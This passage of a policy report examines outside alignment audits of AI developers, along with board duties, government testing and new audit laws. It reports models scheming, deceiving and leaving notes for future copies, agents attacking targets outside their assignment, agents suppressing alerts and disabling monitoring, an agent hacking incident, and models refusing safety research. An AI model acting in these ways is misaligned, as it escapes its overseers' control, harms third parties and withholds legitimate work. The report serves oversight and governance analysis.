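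The rule requiring outside review applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar". METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it, but METR's opinion does not trigger the rule. Even without such a conclusion from Anthropic, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. Such a review may stay private, and the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust.

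Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the leadership approves or rejects them. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. This would make it harder for a chief executive under commercial pressure to dismiss a warning. But the group consists of OpenAI leaders, so directors would still need a source of information outside management. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test it, but this plan covered only that model.

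In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It has one chapter on input from outside experts and another on responsibility for managing risk, but the company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

A duty to reply to auditors would be easy to create. When the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must respond in writing within 90 days and may reject the recommendation only by giving reasons. A developer could adopt the same rule for its replies to auditors, with a shorter deadline before a release.

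### Whether outside findings have changed decisions

An outside finding changes a decision only if the developer would otherwise have decided differently. A company may do what outside advice suggested because its own tests supported the same decision.

In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either to the public or inside the company. The Claude 4 system card reports that this version schemed and deceived at high rates. In some tests it tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, although these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

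Anthropic released a later version on 22 May 2025. It attributed Apollo's results largely, but not entirely, to a fault it had not yet corrected in the early version, which obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt too readily. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at all costs". Anthropic wrote that the final model did not follow such instructions as readily. The system card does not report a second assessment by Apollo, so readers had only Anthropic's own tests as evidence that the problem was mostly gone.

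Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned against. But developers normally keep training a model after an early version, and Anthropic would have had reason to correct this fault anyway. Apollo's warning may have made the correction more urgent or more thorough. The published record does not show that the warning delayed the release or changed the final model. Its clearest effect was to inform the public, since Anthropic published the recommendation even though it was embarrassing.

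METR's May review of the February risk report also had its most visible effect on the public text, which METR expected Anthropic to revise. But by then, Claude Opus 4.6 had been available for three months. Fixing a safeguard is usually easier than delaying a product, and OpenAI made fixes after outside testing in the summer of 2026.

In a contrasting case, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, discusses the decision.

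The reported reason for this decision was OpenAI's own testing, and the company was also under intense public pressure after the Hugging Face attack. The AI Security Institute had found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, which may have led OpenAI to look harder for the same fault in the next model. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over a safety problem, but weak evidence that outside audits cause developers to do so.

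To better judge whether an audit affected a decision, a board could have management write down its provisional decision and reasons before the auditor's report arrives. If the final decision is different, the directors can check whether anything besides the report changed in the meantime.

Some audits have no chance of changing a decision, however well the auditors do their work. Suppose a release is worth *B* to a company and a serious fault would cost it *L*. If the only choice is whether to release, doing so pays when

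P(fault) < B / L

In the earlier example, a clean audit lowered the probability of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%, and an alarm raised it to about 57%. If *L* is five times *B*, the limit is 20%, so the company would release the model after a clean result and hold it back after an alarm. If *L* is only 1.5 times *B*, the limit is 67%, and the company would release the model even after an alarm. The second case is quite possible, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people the company does not have to compensate. Directors can find out which case applies by asking management, before the audit starts, what result would delay the release.

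### What Delaware law asks of directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation. OpenAI's operating company is also a Delaware corporation. Directors of Delaware corporations have a duty of oversight, which the state's courts have developed mainly in lawsuits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf.

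The duty is usually named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Caremark, a healthcare company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud after an investigation of its payments to doctors and had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. The court approved a settlement that required little of the directors, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches it. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make directors liable. Delaware courts later said that a board can fail in two ways, by having no reporting system at all or by having one and knowingly ignoring what it reports.

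*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim that directors failed to set up a system of oversight can survive a motion to dismiss. Three people had died in 2015 after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no procedure for hearing about such problems, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It did not decide whether the directors were liable.

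A company that makes only AI models would have a hard time arguing that model safety is a side issue. But the comparison with Blue Bell is imperfect, because food producers operate under detailed safety laws, and Delaware courts are much readier to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a bad business risk. A warning that a model might scheme against its developer may not concern any breach of law, but one that the company is not following its own safety framework is closer to the Blue Bell case, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

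A board that receives a warning from an auditor has to take it seriously, which in practice means asking management for an answer, considering that answer and checking later that any promised repair was made. It does not have to follow the auditor's recommendation. If directors had read Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, asked what was different about the later version, and recorded why they found the explanation convincing, they would be in a strong position even if the model later caused harm. If managers had never forwarded the advice, and no procedure required them to, the directors' position would be more like that of Blue Bell's board. The system card does not say whether Anthropic's board saw the advice before the release.

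Written minutes matter because shareholders can often obtain them before suing. Damages in such a suit normally go to the company, so members of the public harmed by a model would need a different legal claim.

### The committees that would receive a warning

OpenAI created its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Altman was a member until that September. OpenAI (2025) says the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Since the company's restructuring in 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, so at least one member can question an auditor about methods. Transluce can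 take disputes directly to the committee.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must send each risk report they approve to the whole board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The two executives receive any available outside feedback before they decide, but the policy does not mention sharing it with the board or the Trust. The board also gets a quarterly update on staff reports that the company may have broken its policy, and must be told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic could add a sentence to the policy requiring that auditors' warnings be reported to the board in the same way.

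The Trust's power to act on a warning is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special Class F share and can overrule the Trust together with the employees. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust could therefore order an outside review and still be unable to make the company act on the result. It can address the public through its commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

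Under the voluntary White House Accord, a board committee receives both the internal team's and the outside auditor's reports, so it can look for disagreements between them. This is much harder when management combines the two into one summary. A committee that can stop a release offers much more protection than one that can only read reports. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus, using evidence collected before the Accord existed.

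### What a director can learn from an auditor

Directors without technical training can compare what the auditor tested with what management concludes from it, though they cannot judge whether researchers chose the right scenarios or steered a model with the right vector. If the auditor spent three days on six simulated environments, a director can see that this does not justify a management slide that reads "independently verified as aligned".

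A board director can reasonably expect to learn from an alignment audit whether a competent outsider found serious problems, how thoroughly that outsider was able to investigate, and whether management has dealt with the findings. An interpretability report is more useful for prompting further investigation than for justifying a release. For example, if researchers find signs that a model recognised it was being tested, the director can ask how much management's safety argument depends on those tests.

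The director can put these questions to the auditor:

- What did you ask to see, and what did the company refuse?
- If this model had a serious fault, how likely is it that you would have found it, and what is that estimate based on?
- Which version did you examine, and what has the company changed since?
- What did management ask you to alter in your draft?
- Where do you and management still disagree?
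- Which of your findings would make you hesitate to release the model, if the decision were yours?

The last question is worth asking, though it may make some auditors uncomfortable because they see their job as reporting evidence. Apollo's recommendation on Claude Opus 4 was much easier for a layperson to understand than a table of deception rates.

Directors should hear the answers from the auditor in person. Suppose a warning has to pass through a safety team, an executive and a board secretary, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on clearly. The board has about a 51% chance of receiving it clearly. Even an honest executive could lose the key evidence when preparing a two-page briefing, as Anthropic's automated audit did when it summarised the sabotaging models' transcripts.

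Financial auditing in the United States already works this way. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed company's board appoints the auditor, sets its pay and receives its reports directly. An AI developer's safety committee could do the same, and could meet the auditor regularly without executives present. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessments complement corporate governance but do not replace it. Directors would still need to hear from management, because auditors make mistakes, as the sandbagging game showed, and the company's engineers may be able to explain something that looks suspicious.

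### The incentive not to ask

If a model injures someone, the victim's lawyers may obtain an earlier audit report and use it to show that the company knew about the fault. A company that never looked for the fault can more easily claim that it did not know. Executives who worry about this may leave a sensitive subject out of an audit, ask for an oral briefing instead of a written report, or have their lawyers commission the audit in the hope of keeping it confidential. Each of these choices also leaves the board with less written information.

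Under *Marchand*, directors who set up no way of hearing about a central risk may be liable for that failure. This gives boards some reason to commission audits, but a fairly weak one, because a board can satisfy the duty with a reasonable reporting system, and courts do not require it to commission the most searching audit available.

Selling shares to the public changes what a developer has to consider. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that its models could resist shutdown, resort to blackmail or gain access to other organisations' systems. It also warned that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that people harmed by its models could sue. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Mowshowitz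 thinks Anthropic's understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, since a company may list many risks without making clear how serious they are.

Such warnings mostly describe what could happen, and American courts have sometimes found them misleading when the event had already happened, as a federal appeals court did in 2021 in a case about a security flaw at Google. So if an auditor confirms that a model has evaded its controls, the company may have to tell investors. This gives management another reason to avoid an audit. But directors can be personally liable for serious misstatements in the registration statement, and their main defence is that they made a reasonable investigation and believed the document was accurate. An independent audit would help them prove this, so they may want one even when executives do not.

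## How governments use audits and regulate auditors

Unlike a board, a government can't dismiss an AI developer's managers, so officials who want to see more than the public does need either the company's permission or a law that requires access. Most still rely on permission. The laws on outside audits are new, and the strictest American one won't require an audit until 2028.

### Governments as testers

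Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both began as AI safety institutes and changed their names in 2025.

Developers let the two institutes examine unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs with the American institute in August 2024, agreeing to give it access to major new models before and after release. Testers sometimes see much more than the finished product. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the British institute prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, model versions without refusal training, and the reasoning of the model used to detect dangerous requests. The British institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. CAISI found two flaws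 in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over the agent's session in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which most private auditors can't. They also don't charge developers. But they depend as much as METR does on developers inviting them back, because a developer can leave a voluntary agreement.

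The British institute also tests alignment. When it gave GPT-6 Astra hacking challenges, the model attacked targets outside the assignment in 12% of runs. Clearer instructions cut that to 0.4% (2 of 500), though the true rate could be as high as about 1.3% at 95% confidence. Even at the measured rate, agents would attack the wrong target about 40 times in 10,000 similar tasks.

In an earlier case study, the institute tested four frontier models for sabotage by having them work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. The tasks included safety research, and the institute confirmed no sabotage by any of the models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research, and a refusal provides no evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged the task.

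As of November 2026, neither the US nor the British institute could stop a release by itself. Their staff could warn the developer, advise ministers or publish their findings, but the developer decided whether to release the model. NPR reported that the White House Accord signalled no government regulation for now. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts the state's plans with the "voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington".

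### Laws on outside audits

| Law | Duty | Auditor | Start | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them; the European Commission may run its own evaluation | The developer or an outsider; for the Commission, its AI Office or independent experts | Duties from August 2025, Commission powers from August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
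| EU code of practice | Signatories must use outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Since August 2025, for developers that sign | No penalty of its own; following the code helps to show compliance with the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance with the law and of internal controls | Independent third party with expertise in frontier AI safety | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
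| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state must set criteria for verification organisations | Organisations the state designates | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Suspension or loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law must register | Registered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports, but no outside audit | None | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
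| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Outside review of large developers | Licensed verification organisations | Not yet law | Includes loss of a verifier's licence |

Of the authorities in the table, only the European Commission already has an explicit power to take a model off the market. The AI Act lets developers do their own testing, but the Commission may evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents leave the model's compliance in doubt, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

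A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which began work on 1 June 2026, can also issue warnings. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a specific risk, after which the Commission can investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand a developer's documents if a third of its members support the request. The Commission's powers over these models began only in August, so there is little evidence of how readily it will use those powers.

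The EU's code of practice goes further than the Act by asking signatories to hire outside evaluators. Signatories may skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They may also skip it if they search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The second exemption responds to a real shortage of qualified evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms is also more likely to find nobody.

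Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

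This is a compliance review, not an alignment audit, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, although frontier AI has no agreed detailed standards yet. The fines are small for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay a fine no larger than the auditor's bill, though it would also have to explain itself publicly. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, 100 times the Illinois maximum for a repeated violation.

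California has instead written rules for auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) directs a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". These organisations must have technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. If they redact documents they file with the state, they must describe and justify the redactions in the published versions. Anthropic was not obliged to do this for METR's November report.

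AB 1405 creates the register. An early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This standard is easier to meet in a small field than the 12-month bans, but leaves more room for dispute. The register covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a team that only tests whether a model schemes would probably not have to register.

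New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent to the Illinois audit obligation, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

A federal law could replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set national rules for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an earlier draft from June called for audits twice a year by organisations certified by CAISI. That draft would have let CAISI, which now needs permission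 to test a model, decide who may audit the model's developer.

The June draft would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws on how companies build models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passed such a rule before 2028, the rule could displace the Illinois audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit. In September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing. Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought Congress might vote on a combined package in December.

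### What California's experts recommended

On 18 September, before the new laws took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state agency to speed up both of them and to report within two months on going further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas the experts had to consider, including making developers house a designated verification organisation on site and having such organisations verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments against adequate standards.

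The state published the resulting report on 18 November. The agency wrote it with advice from four experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. It recommends that outside testing be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, and that the state set baseline standards for all developers. Under its proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

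The governor's headline list is less definite about embedded auditors than his September question. An auditor would almost certainly need some lasting presence at the company to test a model throughout training, but "ongoing" oversight could mean either a permanent team or a visit at each stage. An auditor who visits only at agreed times is less likely to hear about a problem that appeared and disappeared between visits.

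CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, under the proposals, the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, as Gujarat's experiment did with factories. METR's Rif Saurous had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, though this change would not by itself protect what they tell a private auditor.

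The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September includes some of the same measures without a law. NPR reports that the six companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values. The companies also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. These pledges, together with the internal checks and the reports to a board committee, would be a reasonable outline for a statute.

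But it isn't a statute or a regulation. A signatory that never hired an auditor would break a promise, but that alone wouldn't break any law, and no agency is responsible for fining it. The wording is also broad enough that METR's six staff with Anthropic laptops would satisfy it, and a consultancy that spent a week reading policies might too.

A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. If a company falsely tells customers or investors that an independent auditor checks its safety practices, those customers or investors, or a public prosecutor, may be able to sue it for deception. The court would judge the false statement, and the Accord itself would remain unenforceable. The risk of such a lawsuit encourages companies to describe their audits accurately, but also to keep the descriptions vague.

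### Audit results as legal evidence

Governments need stronger evidence for some purposes than for others. Under the Illinois law, a developer would use its yearly audit mainly to show compliance. The attorney general can start from the deviations the auditor lists, although according to Levi and colleagues, the state receives the same redacted copy as the public. In the EU, an alert from the scientific panel can lead to an investigation before anyone has proved a violation.

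An uncertain audit result can justify asking a developer for documents, but it would be weak grounds for a fine. In the earlier example of an audit that catches 60% of faults, there was still a 43% chance that the model was sound after the audit raised an alarm. Officials can get better evidence by using powers that the auditor lacks, such as a subpoena for the passages that the developer redacted.

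Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have given audits much more weight in court than the final law does. In one version, a developer whose model had a certificate would have had a complete defence if someone sued over harm from that model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. The final law makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. The final rule is better while detection rates are so uncertain, since a victim should not lose a case because of a test that may have had little chance of finding the fault.

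On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. The court has not ruled on either claim.

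Most of the evidence in press accounts of the complaint comes from OpenAI, so the suit may not test how well an outside audit stands up as evidence. The complaint relies on the company's count of more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint's figure of about 700 attacking agents matches METR's August report, but the state may not have relied on METR, because OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

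The state has a good legal reason to start with the company's own words, because American courts generally admit a party's statements as evidence against it. An outsider's report is hearsay if the state offers it to prove that its contents are true, so unless an exception applied, the state would probably have to call the researchers as witnesses. OpenAI's lawyers could then question their methods, and the investigators have already acknowledged some weaknesses. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. The Next Web reports that they could not rule out that it had lied or presented a misleading picture. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

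Such questioning would cast less doubt on individual messages than on totals. The state can also demand the full records and have its own experts repeat the analysis.

OpenAI has also cited the outside reports to defend itself. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published "detailed technical and independent reports" as part of an extensive effort to understand what went wrong. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major developer had identified. Inviting auditors after the attack may help show good faith, but it provides little evidence about whether the safeguards were adequate beforehand.

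The outcome of California's suit may matter more for audits than the evidence does. The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would also force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge who ordered this would need someone to check that OpenAI complied, and courts often appoint an outside monitor to do so. The monitor would be an auditor who answers to the judge and could report a refusal of access as a breach of the order.

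### Overseeing the auditors

Governments that rely on auditors need someone to check the auditors' work. The simplest approach is accreditation, in which a public body decides who is competent and independent enough to start auditing. California's designation scheme does this, and the FRONTIER Act would do it with licences. A licence excludes people with no relevant skill, but it is much less informative about whether a qualified team examined a particular model thoroughly enough.

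American financial auditors also face inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors pick some finished audits and check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023 they found serious shortfalls in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They favor risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still high for a profession with detailed rules and a century of practice.

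An equivalent body for AI could reread a sample of transcripts, check whether they support the auditor's conclusions, and ask what the developer had refused to show the auditor. It would need its own right of access to the developer's secrets. Otherwise the developer could stop it from checking an auditor's most important evidence. SB 813 requires procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security, but it does not require routine inspection of finished audits.

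The FRONTIER Act would rely more on results. Fathom (2026), which backs the bill and sponsored SB 813, praises it for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. It argues this is better than writing one testing method into law, because the methods will change. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

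Judging verifiers by results works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a verifier wrongly clears five developers, each with a 2% chance per year of a serious incident. There would still be a 60% chance that none of them had one within five years. Meanwhile, a lenient verifier might win clients from stricter ones, as lenient auditors could in Gujarat.

Regulators could learn sooner whether auditors can find faults by requiring them to find planted ones before they receive a licence. The exam would have to be fairly large to be useful. If each applicant examined ten models with one planted fault each and had to find at least five, a good team that finds 60% of faults would fail about 17% of the time, while a poor team that finds 30% would pass about 15% of the time. With 30 such models and a pass mark of 14, both error rates fall to between 4% and 5%. The exam would also need models without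 planted faults, so that regulators could count false alarms.

Common standards would make audits easier to compare, but a voluntary standard cannot force developers to comply. According to AEF-1, the standard Transluce is using at OpenAI, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five days for its test of Astra and reduced the scope to fit, but then received only four. SecureBio disclosed these limits because it had adopted AEF-1, so readers know the work was rushed.

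Developers sell the same models in many countries, so there is also a case for shared international rules. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to build until the United States has a domestic one.

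### The case against mandates now

Some opponents argue that governments are regulating a profession that barely exists. At a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", saying that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging auditors' quality. According to a Citizen Portal summary of the hearing, the Chamber's representative warned that a register without such standards "will breed distrust". Many researchers share this doubt. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

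A supporter of the bill replied at the same hearing that business could not work without audited accounts. The history of accounting partly supports him. Congress began to require audits of companies that sold shares to the public in the 1930s, but American accountants did not adopt their first formal set of generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. They had tightened their procedures in 1939, after auditors of the drug company McKesson & Robbins missed roughly $20 million in fictitious assets. So a mandate can come before the standards and help to produce them. But investors lost money before auditors learned some of those lessons, and the first big failure of an AI audit could do far more serious harm than financial loss.

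The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that developers often give outside testers only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A sudden mandate could spread the same few people even more thinly. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also warn that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, as well as people who can examine a company's incentives. Computing costs are another constraint. The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free.

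However, the laws cover very few companies. If ten developers each needed two audits a year, the 20 audits would cost about $20 million at the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' price for AAL-2. A field of a few dozen organisations could probably grow to meet that demand by 2028, especially if the law guaranteed the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can almost dictate terms at present, and that only a legal mandate, including rules on how extensive evaluations must be, would change the balance of power. On this view, the lack of a mandate causes some of the poor quality that opponents cite, such as four-day tests.

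Adding auditors does not remove the danger of false reassurance. Suppose a developer's own staff catch 50% of serious faults before release, and a mandatory audit would independently catch 30%. Together they would miss 35%. But if managers relied on the audit and cut their own testing until it caught only 20%, the two would miss 56%, more than the 50% that staff would have missed without an audit. Companies that do the minimum to satisfy a rule, as O'Shaughnessy expects many to do, could end up in this position.

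Lawmakers can reduce the danger by keeping developers responsible for harm even after a clean audit, as SB 813 does in its final form. They can also require auditors to state what they could not examine, and officials can avoid language that sounds like an endorsement. For example, SB 813 requires the agency to post a notice that its criteria do not recommend any AI system. Under those conditions, a law that requires access, enough time and an honest published report is defensible even with today's methods. Because auditors cannot yet say how many dangerous models would pass an audit, it would not be defensible for a law to let developers release any model that passes.
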